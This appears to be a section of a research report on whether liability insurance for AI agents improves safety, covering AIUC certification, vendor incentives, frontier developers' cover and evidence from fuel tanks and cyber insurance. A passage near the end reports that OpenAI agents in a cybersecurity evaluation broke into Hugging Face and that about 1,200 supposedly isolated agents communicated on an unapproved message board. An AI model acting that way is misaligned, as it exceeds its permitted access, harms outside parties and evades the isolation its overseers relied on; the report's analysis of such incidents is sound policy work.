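AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC likewise has a commercial reason to let vendors pass. It also helps them fix gaps before the tests, so it partly tests its own advice. Another possible conflict is that AIUC's early investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, whose models many AI vendors use (Fortune, 2025).

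AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance makes them stricter, because they would lose money if the agents they certified caused losses. The argument is sound for a company that pays the claims itself. But TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, so they presumably pay most or all of any claim. How much AIUC would lose depends on its agreements with them. The insurers could stop working with AIUC after a run of bad claims, but liability claims may take years to arrive, and AIUC would earn money from new customers in the meantime.

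The reply is even weaker when a vendor gets the certificate but buys no insurance through AIUC, because AIUC loses only some of its reputation if the vendor's agent causes harm. A certificate is therefore more convincing when the insurer that would pay the claims has read the full test report and based its terms on it. A customer can ask the vendor's broker whether the insurer has done this.

Zeltser still recommends treating the AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, which a SOC 2 report doesn't provide. AIUC-1 concentrates on the agent, so ISO 42001 can supplement it by covering how the vendor manages AI.

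### After the policy starts

Trout and colleagues suggest auditing insured vendors in two rounds, with time for repairs in between. Vendors that fix the problems keep their certificate and terms, and the others face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. They also hope that model providers and cloud companies will eventually share usage data with insurers. An insurer could then notice before the next audit that a support agent had begun to give financial advice, or that the vendor had turned off a content filter.

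If a vendor switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use an untested product for three months. In its consultation response, AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after any material change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or scale of use. Usually only the affected parts need new tests. Harbor already remeasures agents when their model, tools or data change.

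When a claim arrives, the insurer has to find out what the agent did and which safeguards were on. A model's written explanation of its reasoning is weak evidence, because it may not match the steps the model took. AIUC therefore recommends keeping records of the agent's inputs, tool use, permissions and any human approvals. An insurer can use these records to compare the safeguards that were on with those the vendor described in its application.

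If the two differ, the insurer may refuse to pay. Trout and colleagues expect a lapsed certificate to have the same effect. In cyber insurance, an out-of-date or misrepresented security certificate may start a dispute over cover. They also warn that fear of liability can lead companies to hide the findings of an investigation. To prevent this, they want governments to change liability and court discovery rules and to require disclosure of serious incidents. They also recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report on what caused the loss before settling a major claim. Other vendors benefit only if the insurer then adds what it learned to its own tests and conditions.

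### Three incentives compared

An insurer can reward or punish a vendor by changing the price, refusing to sell or renew the policy, or refusing to pay a claim. These measures differ greatly in strength. Suppose $10 million of cover costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year (2% to 3% of the limit) and the insurer offers 20% off for good controls. The discount saves the vendor $40,000 to $60,000 a year. If the necessary tests and repairs cost $100,000 a year, the discount alone doesn't justify them.

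Real discounts may be worth even less. AgentInsured's estimate implies a premium of $30,000 to $90,000 for this limit, so a 20% discount would save only $6,000 to $18,000. Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance discounts of up to 25% for good security, but even that would save at most $75,000 in this example.

Now suppose a customer won't sign a one-year, $5 million contract unless the vendor is insured, and no insurer will cover the vendor until the product passes the tests. At a 20% profit margin, losing the contract would cost the vendor $1 million, which is about 17 to 25 times the discount and ten times the cost of the tests.

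The third incentive depends on how likely a claim is and whether the vendor could pay it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a $2 million claim, which the insurer would refuse to pay if the vendor had stopped testing. For a vendor with enough money, the expected cost of a refusal is $100,000 a year. The small vendor from the hiring example has only $300,000 to lose, so its expected cost is $15,000 a year.

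| What the tests gain the vendor | Value in a year | Worth spending $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% discount | $40,000 to $60,000 | No |
| The $5 million contract | $1 million | Yes |
| Payment of a claim, for a vendor that could pay it | $100,000 | Only just |
| Payment of a claim, for the small vendor | $15,000 | No |

Refusing the claim is also the worst option for the customer and the injured person, who may then go unpaid. A customer should prefer an insurer that checks the controls first and refuses to sell the policy to one that takes the premium and checks only after an accident.

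Access to contracts is the strongest of the three incentives, but it works only if the vendor can't get easier cover elsewhere. A second insurer may offer the same $10 million after a short questionnaire, and its certificate of insurance would look the same to the customer. Trout and colleagues expect the pressure to offer easier cover to grow when insurers compete hard for business, and they hope a shared standard will set a minimum. The customer can name the tests in the supply contract without waiting for that standard. Much of any improvement would then be due to the customer's requirement, though the insurer may still contribute expertise and a financial interest in the result.

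A requirement to pass underwriting also gives the vendor no reason to do more than pass. A premium discount can reward each further improvement, so it may still persuade the vendor to make inexpensive ones. For example, a vendor might spend an afternoon turning on a transaction limit to save $40,000, even though it wouldn't hire a testing team for that amount.

### Telling real underwriting from paperwork

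A customer can learn a good deal by asking for the insurance application, the latest test report and the policy's conditions.

| | Signs that the policy changes practice | Signs of paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The underwriter checks permissions and logs, and questions the person in charge | The vendor ticks boxes and nobody checks the answers |
| Tests | The pass mark is fixed in advance, and some products fail | The report gives the number of tests but no failures |
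| Scope | The report names the product, model version, tools and data | The report refers only to "the agent" |
| Price | The insurer can say what a particular control would save | Every vendor in the sector pays the same rate |
| Repairs | Each fault has a deadline and a retest | The insurer makes recommendations and never follows them up |
| Product changes | A new model or tool leads to new tests | The next check is at renewal |
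| Claims | Cover depends on controls that the insurer checked beforehand | The insurer first examines the controls after a loss |

No single sign is decisive. A quote within an hour suggests that the underwriting is only paperwork if the insurer has just a questionnaire, but it may be reasonable if the insurer already has a detailed test report from the previous month. A vendor that can show it failed a test, fixed the problem and passed a retest has given better evidence of change than one whose product passed everything the first time.

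For the hiring tool, such a record might show that the first test found a large gap between age groups, that the insurer refused cover until the vendor reduced the gap, and that a retest confirmed the reduction. Even then, the vendor might have found and fixed the problem without an insurer. To find out how much difference insurance makes, someone would have to compare vendors whose insurers require such tests with similar vendors whose insurers don't, and count the faults that remain in each group's products.

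## Whether insurers' conditions reach frontier developers

In Armilla's examples, the vendors that needed insurance to win a contract sold products such as hiring software, AI-generated video and voice agents. None was a frontier developer. An insurer can ask such a vendor to add filters or limit an agent's permissions, but the vendor can't retrain a model that it rents. Insurance requirements can change the model itself only if the vendor, its insurer or the customer puts pressure on the developer.

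### Pricing by model and switching

An insurer could charge less for products built on safer models. Testudo already considers whose model an applicant uses when it sets a price. If vendors switched to models that were cheaper to insure, developers of the other models would lose sales.

The sums are probably too small for insurers' conditions to influence frontier developers. Suppose a vendor pays $60,000 a year for $10 million of cover and $2 million a year to the developer whose model it uses. The insurer adds 20% to the premium, or $12,000, because of the model. Moving to another model would cost $300,000 in rewriting and testing, so the vendor would need 25 years of lower premiums to recover the cost. The developer would hardly notice if the vendor left. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, gives Anthropic's revenue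 for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. The vendor's $2 million would be about sixteen minutes of that revenue, and a thousand such vendors would account for about eleven days.

Customers do switch models for other reasons. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, partly because people disliked several versions of its Opus model, though its revenue still grew 45% in three months. Developers therefore have reason to care what vendors want, but insurance would influence developers only if vendors cared about it roughly as much as quality. Vendors might care that much if insurers refused to cover any product built on a particular model, but they won't over a $12,000 surcharge.

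Insurers also find it hard to tell which model is safer. They test the finished product, and its low error rate may be due to the vendor's filters rather than the model. To compare models, they would have to run the same product on each one and repeat the tests with every new version.

A premium based on a vendor's choice of model may not reflect that model's safety. If 80 of an insurer's 100 policies depend on one developer's model, the insurer has good reason to charge more to the next vendor that uses it, even if that model is the safest available. This surcharge encourages vendors to spread across different models, which reduces the insurer's risk of facing many claims at once but gives developers no reason to make their models safer.

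### Usage data from developers

An insurer might also learn about a model from the usage data that Trout and colleagues hope developers will share. Car insurers collect similar data with telematics, devices that report how a policyholder drives. The Institute for Law & AI gives telematics as an example of how insurers control their losses. But car insurers use these devices to learn about the driver, not the carmaker, and an AI insurer would likewise learn about the vendor from usage data. The developer could provide that data without disclosing its own test results or known faults.

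An insurer that covered many vendors might still detect a fault in a model they all use. If agents sold by forty unrelated vendors began to ignore spending limits in the same week, the model would be the likely cause, but no single vendor would have that evidence. The insurer could warn the developer, and it would want the fault fixed quickly if it had to pay for the resulting losses.

Developers have little reason to agree to report on the vendors they supply. Those vendors may object, and someone who sues the developer could use the same records. Because three developers dominate the market, an insurer can't easily avoid one that refuses. An Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues, but it says their authorship doesn't mean their employers endorse it.

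Insurers can do business for a long time without such checks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let underwriters reduce risk instead of only pricing it.

### Exclusions for upstream failure

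Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude upstream failures for now because one fault could cost an insurer far more than it collects in premiums. If an insurer sells a $5 million policy to each of eighty vendors using the same model, a fault in that model could cost it $400 million. At $30,000 each, the vendors pay it $2.4 million a year.

The exclusion protects the insurer but also removes the insurer's reason to ask how the developer tests its models. The vendor then bears the loss, but a small vendor has few assets to lose and little influence over its supplier.

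The exclusion's wording determines how much coverage it removes. False answers usually originate in the rented model, so an insurer could describe almost any of them as an upstream failure. A customer should ask for a narrower exclusion, limited to outages and faulty updates that cause losses at many companies at once. The policy should still cover the vendor's own mistakes, such as failing to retest its product after an update.

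### Recovering a paid claim from the developer

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, a process called subrogation. If a developer's faulty model update made a vendor's hiring tool reject older applicants, the vendor's insurer could pay the applicants and then sue the developer. This would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the fault, and an insurer can afford a lawsuit that would be too expensive for a small vendor.

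However, the insurer gets only the rights the vendor had, so the vendor's contract with the developer limits what the insurer can recover. The table shows a $3 million claim caused by the model. The figures are invented and leave out deductibles and legal costs.

| Vendor's policy | Vendor's contract with the developer | Vendor's insurer pays | Most the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes upstream failure | Cap of $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000, to the vendor |
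| Covers upstream failure | Cap of $200,000 | $3 million | $200,000, to the insurer |
| Covers upstream failure | Waiver of such claims | $3 million | Nothing |
| Covers upstream failure | Uncapped indemnity for such claims | $3 million | $3 million, to the insurer |

The insurer would also have to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the vendor's instructions or its decision to use the model for hiring. The developer would hold much of the evidence. Few insurers would pay experts to investigate when only $200,000 is at stake, and the vendor may not want its insurer to sue its most important supplier.

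*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities. Even an uncapped indemnity covers only the claims it names. For example, an indemnity for copyright claims might let an insurer recover everything it paid to a photographer but nothing it paid to rejected applicants.

The cap doesn't bind people outside the contract, such as those who can claim from the developer under the EU's new product liability rules. Their claims give the developer a reason to take care whether or not the vendor is insured.

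### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

A customer can also demand insurance from the developer itself if it rents the model directly or is large enough to negotiate with both its supplier and the developer. The effect of this demand depends on the cover the developer already has.

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Dey (2025) summarised for Reuters. The figure came from unnamed people, and another person said the true amount was significantly lower. All of them agreed the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI may have changed its cover since.

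Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that OpenAI used, told the newspaper that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Aon has a financial interest in the subject because it earns money by arranging insurance and its alternatives, but Anthropic described the same problem a year later in a document meant to attract investors.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause. Anthropic also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing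 Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Companies must tell investors about possible risks, and a full list helps protect the company if investors later sue, so these warnings are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate its insurance to prospective shareholders.

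Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is firmer evidence because the loss has already happened. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for it. The settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover, but only about 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand.

Suppose a bank asks OpenAI for $10 million of cover. If the cover reported in 2025 is still in force and applies to the bank's risks, OpenAI can satisfy the bank by sending a certificate, without changing anything. The bank would also share the policy's limit with other claimants. If one fault harmed 1,000 customers, even $300 million would come to only $300,000 each. The bank could demand a separate policy, but it has few comparable suppliers to choose from, and its contract is a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

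An uncapped indemnity from a company with $131 billion is worth more to the bank than a $10 million insurance policy, as long as the indemnity covers the relevant claims. It also gives the developer a direct financial reason to prevent the loss. A customer negotiating with a frontier developer should therefore prioritize the indemnity and the liability cap over insurance. A customer negotiating with a small vendor needs insurance as well.

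### Why a rich company may keep its own risk

A company that can pay its own losses avoids paying for an insurer's costs and profit margin. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a $300 million claim. The expected loss is $3 million a year, and an insurer might charge $6 million. A small company may pay the extra $3 million because the claim would bankrupt it. For a company with $131 billion, the claim is about 0.2% of its money, so it has little reason to pay the extra $3 million.

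Large companies often buy insurance partly for the insurer's help in preventing losses and handling claims. A frontier developer has less use for help with prevention, because it probably knows more about its models than any insurer does.

Some companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which keeps a reserve to pay claims. By October 2025, OpenAI had discussed forming a captive and had considered setting aside investors' money, according to Dey. Dey also reports that Anthropic was using some of its own funds for possible settlements. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes captives spreading quickly among owners of AI data centres, but those captives cover physical risks, not liability for what a model does.

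A company that insures itself keeps the full financial incentive to prevent a loss if it can pay for all of it, but it lacks the judgment of an outsider whose own money is at stake. An independent insurer can compare several developers, demand a test or refuse to sell cover. A captive insurer is owned by the company it covers, so its managers answer to the company whose risk they assess. If they set the premium too low, the parent company pays less now and perhaps more later.

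Reinsurance can restore some of this scrutiny. If a captive keeps the first $300 million of a loss and wants a reinsurer to pay the next $300 million, the reinsurer may ask to see the developer's tests. It will ask less if the policy excludes catastrophic failures of the model, since it would not have to pay for them.

A captive can also let a developer meet an insurance clause without an outside examination of its model. The clause for the hiring tool required an insurer rated at least A-:VII, which rules out an unrated captive. However, a rated insurer can issue the policy and pass nearly all the risk to the captive through reinsurance, which is called fronting. The customer is still protected because the rated insurer owes the claim. But that insurer mainly needs to know whether the captive can reimburse it, so the certificate doesn't show that anyone outside the developer examined the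 model. A customer that wants such an examination should ask how much of the risk returns to the developer.

### Why developers may take too little care

Rich developers that pay for their own mistakes have a reason to be careful even without an insurer. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that several pressures lead frontier developers to take too little care, and that an insurer could correct some of these pressures. Trout works for AIUC but states in the paper that AIUC did not fund the research.

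Even a rich company can be unable to pay the damages it owes if the harm is large enough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes its reported net loss of about $80 billion for those six months to an accounting change in the value of its notes as its share price rose. But the company had also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, six times the money it had on hand.

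Anthropic could therefore easily pay a $1 billion judgment, and could pay a $50 billion one with difficulty. It probably couldn't pay $500 billion, especially because a disaster on that scale would make investors reluctant to provide more money. A frontier developer has a financial reason to prevent the losses that supply contracts usually deal with, but much less reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and an even larger one.

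Developers are also under pressure from competition. Trout argues that their survival may depend on the race for market share, and that this race distorts how they divide research spending. Anthropic's filing gives this argument some support. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns there that delaying a model for more testing could harm its competitive position. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and won't slow down much unless the whole industry does.

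But developers don't always put speed first. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of its shareholders. That duty may encourage care, but it doesn't remove the competition the filing describes.

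A company that pays for safety research can't keep all the benefits. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of three developers $60 million in losses. No developer would pay for the project alone, but an insurer that bore all three companies' losses would, because it would save $180 million. The Institute for Law & AI points out that car insurers invest in research such as headlight design for this reason.

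Current policies are too small for an insurer to do the same with frontier AI. If each of the three developers had $300 million of cover and a 1% chance each year of using all of it, the insurer's expected claims would be $9 million a year. Even research that prevented every claim would take about eleven years to repay its $100 million cost.

Developers also share a reputation. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warns investors that a safety incident at another company could hurt its own business. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. A developer considering a risky release has reason to count the sales it might lose, but not the sales its competitors might lose.

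The danger grows when several companies decide separately. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one would release such a model would be about 41%. The least cautious company determines the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Trout adds that a young industry full of start-ups is prone to overconfidence. An insurer may judge the risk more soberly because it loses money in a disaster and gains little if the product succeeds. But Trout also acknowledges that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business.

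Trout expects insurers to improve safety least where losses are small or where the product harms its buyers, because careless companies already lose customers in those cases. Insurers could do more about catastrophes that harm people outside the market. Insurance clauses in supply contracts mostly concern the customer's own losses and claims against the customer, so they involve insurers where Trout thinks insurers are least needed.

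### A break-in before any sale

An AI system can also harm others before its developer sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face was not buying the agents. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

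Several kinds of policy might respond to such an attack. The table is based on common wording and not on either company's own policies.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's cyber insurance | Investigation, repairs and lost income | An AI exclusion, if the policy has one |
| Developer's general liability | Injury or damage to tangible property | Data usually doesn't count as tangible property |
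| Developer's errors and omissions | Mistakes in products or services for others | The developer was testing the agents, not serving a customer |
| Developer's cyber liability | Claims over a failure of its computer security | The insurer may argue that nobody breached the developer's security |
| Developer's AI liability | Harmful actions by AI agents | The policy may cover only named products in commercial use |

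The victim's cyber insurance is the most likely to pay, because it covers break-ins and normally doesn't depend on who is behind them. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Liability caps in the developer's customer contracts would not limit that claim if the victim is not a customer. An insurer may therefore recover more easily from a developer after an attack on an outsider than after a loss to a paying customer, unless the outsider and the developer have another contract that limits their claims.

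An ordinary supply contract could hardly have required insurance for the attack, because there was no sale and so no customer to ask for it. A company that already buys other OpenAI products could insist on insurance for harm caused during development and testing, but it would be using its bargaining power mainly to protect strangers instead of negotiating a better indemnity for itself.

A developer's suppliers have a stronger reason to ask for insurance. For example, if AI agents attack someone from a cloud provider's computers during an evaluation, the victim could sue the provider. The provider could require the developer to carry liability insurance from an independent insurer, under a policy that expressly covers testing and does not exclude autonomous actions. The insurer would then have a reason to check, before the test began, whether the agents could reach the internet or each other.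 In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board.

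## What other industries show about insurers and harm

Insurers have long covered dangerous products and workplaces, so other industries offer evidence on whether insurers reduce harm. Trout sets a demanding test, which insurers pass only if companies that are already liable for their accidents cause less harm after buying insurance, even counting the extra carelessness that insurance encourages.

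Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year when its companies are liable but uninsured. Insurance makes them less careful, which adds 20 accidents, while the insurers' inspections and conditions prevent 15. The insurers have prevented accidents, but the total still rises to 105. If they had prevented 30, the total would have fallen to 90. Trout calls a fall like this a "net regulatory effect" and argues that it can happen only where something else, such as bankruptcy or competition, was already making companies too careless.

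### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. The Cato Institute published a shorter version that focuses on information and competition. Insurers collect accident data to set prices, and the same data help them see which precautions work. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also gains from every loss it prevents.

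A price can be more flexible than a rule. A regulator has to decide whether every warehouse needs sprinklers. An insurer can instead offer a premium discount worth $8,000 over the life of a sprinkler system. An owner who can install sprinklers for $5,000 will do so, and one who would have to spend $20,000 won't.

Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so individual owners buy it less often than would be best for everyone. Insurers often take 20% off the premiums of owners who buy it.

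Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, have criticised this theory. Sceptics like them argue that most of what insurers do only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A deductible, for example, makes a company more careful only because it leaves part of the risk uninsured. Trout thinks they have a point, but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot.

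Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer spends $50,000 helping a vendor fix its hiring tool, and the vendor moves to a cheaper insurer at renewal, the new insurer gets the benefit. But they agree that insurers specialising in one industry can be quite effective at reducing losses.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence comes from leaks in underground fuel tanks, most of which are at petrol stations. In the late 1980s, the US government began to require tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate others for the damage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created public funds to pay these costs. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a tank each year, the same for a new tank as for an old, rusting one.

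By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared the three states over fourteen years, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
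|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Across roughly 26,000 sites, that means about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 a leak, Michigan avoided about $400 million in cleanup costs.

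This may overstate the effect, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more to prevent. If its leak rate had fallen by 46%, as in Illinois, the rate would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that measure, private insurance still prevented about 2,000 leaks.

Yin and colleagues considered other explanations for the difference. Many sites closed during the 1990s, but the share still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois, so closures can't explain it. Hidden leaks also seem unlikely to explain much. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. However, only Michigan changed its insurance system, so something else that changed there could still account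 for part of the result.

The private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace old tanks. In 2004, one insurer charged $185 a year for the safest new double-walled tank and $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. Over thirty years, the lower premiums for a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300, while the tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a typical 1975 system of bare steel tanks.

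These insurers could learn a lot about whether a tank would leak from its age and material, and steel rusts in much the same way from one decade to the next. An insurer pricing an AI agent has fewer reliable signs to go on, and the agent may change within months.

The study only partly answers Trout's question, because the tank owners in Illinois and Indiana were also covered, by funds that charged everyone the same fee. It shows that risk-priced insurance led to fewer leaks than flat-fee funds did, but not that either was better than liability alone. In AI, an insurer would resemble a flat-fee fund if it charged every vendor in a sector the same rate, however well each vendor tested its product.

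Research on judgment-proof companies comes closer to answering the question. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines after a leak fail, because small companies that own tanks can escape the fines, but not the premiums, by going bankrupt. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But other studies Trout cites found that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased that pollution and at best reduced it slightly.

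### Drivers, directors and employers

According to Trout, a 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. A more recent US study, by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, looked at drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer once they took part. The two findings are compatible because Jin and Vasserman compared insured drivers with and without monitoring. Monitoring might reduce accidents among insured drivers even if insurance had increased them.

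Insurers of company directors have done less to prevent harm. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that these insurers often didn't take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. Directors' policies tend to be large, so a large policy alone doesn't ensure that an insurer will supervise the company it covers.

The evidence on employment claims is the most relevant to the hiring tool. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits, and did much less to promote the fair workplaces that the law was meant to create. An insurer might advise the tool's vendor to fix a bias against older applicants, or to keep fewer records of how the tool ranked them. Either could reduce the insurer's losses by lowering the number of successful claims, but only fixing the bias would help the applicants.

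### Electrical standards and anaesthesia

Supporters of insurance for AI often point to insurers' past successes. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. It studied them, wrote standards and certified products such as light bulbs. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and the AIUC co-founders Dattani and Kvist, describes this as a model for AI. It also credits insurers' crash tests and campaign for airbags with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century.

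It is hard to say how much of such progress insurers caused. Cars, roads, medicine and traffic laws all changed over the century, and the campaign for airbags worked partly by persuading the government to require them. For the fuel tanks, a simple before-and-after comparison in Michigan would overstate the effect of private insurance. Leaks there fell by 61%, but they also fell sharply in Illinois, which suggests that between three fifths and three quarters of Michigan's improvement would have happened anyway.

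Insurers can help prevent harm by sharing their claims records, as they did in anaesthesia. The Closed Claims Project collected malpractice claims over anaesthesia that insurers had settled or otherwise closed. A single hospital may see a particular fatal mistake only once in many years, but claims from many hospitals can reveal a pattern. Trout and colleagues say that the project turned this data into best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply, and that insurance also became easier to get. Hospitals adopted better monitoring equipment in the same period, so it's unclear how much the claims data contributed to the fall in deaths. The method still seems well suited to AI, where each vendor sees only its own failures, provided that insurers record what went wrong and share it.

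### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI because it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. The business grew after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Once people knew about a breach, they could sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, cite a 2015 estimate that a breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 to notify people.

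In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how the cyber insurance market could grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which defences worked and then reward companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their demands every year, much faster than the government could change its rules. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that little of this happened.

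Cyber insurers lacked data because the law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other incidents. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, led to far more claims in 2019 and 2020 than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

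Insurers also struggled to judge how well each customer protected itself. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity beyond a password, and still have old accounts protected only by a password. Thorough inspections would have found more of these gaps, but brokers and customers pressed for light checks, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones could lose business to one that didn't.

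Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most based premiums on revenue and industry. Two retailers with $50 million in revenue might each pay $40,000 for the same cover, even if one spent $200,000 more a year on security. The careful retailer would still avoid some uninsured losses, but its insurer would give it no extra reason to spend the money.

Lawyers have sometimes made it harder for insurers to learn from their own claims. After an attack, an insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which defences were missing, because people suing the company could use that record against it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that this has happened and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company.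 That company may then leave the same weakness in place.

Practice has improved since then. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and get information from cloud providers. They also widely require controls such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that looks for signs of attack on individual computers. Riedenstein credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication common, but software companies and regulators promoted it too.

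Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require such controls, but say insurers have struggled to make sure companies maintain them and to work out which matter most. A 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which Trout quotes, found that insurers' growing use of data and technology had done little to change their behaviour and was "largely symbolic". Some of the improvements Trout describes may have come later.

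Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premium income in claims, a share known as the loss ratio. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff see it as a sign that insurers understood little about ransomware.

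A steady loss ratio shows that insurers charge enough, but not that their customers are safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims has a loss ratio of 50%. If attacks double and the insurer doubles its prices, it collects $200 million and pays $100 million, so the ratio is still 50%.

A better test would count successful attacks, as Yin and colleagues counted leaks, at similar companies before and after their insurers began to require a particular control. The count would have to include attacks that never led to a claim, because a higher deductible makes small claims pointless, and the resulting drop in claims could be mistaken for better security.

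### The dispute over AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history, and Trout's 2026 article replies to them. Trout's employer, AIUC, would gain from the article's recommendations, though Trout did the research before joining. Schwarcz and Wolff are university professors, and Schwarcz and Abraham had already argued against relying on insurers as regulators.

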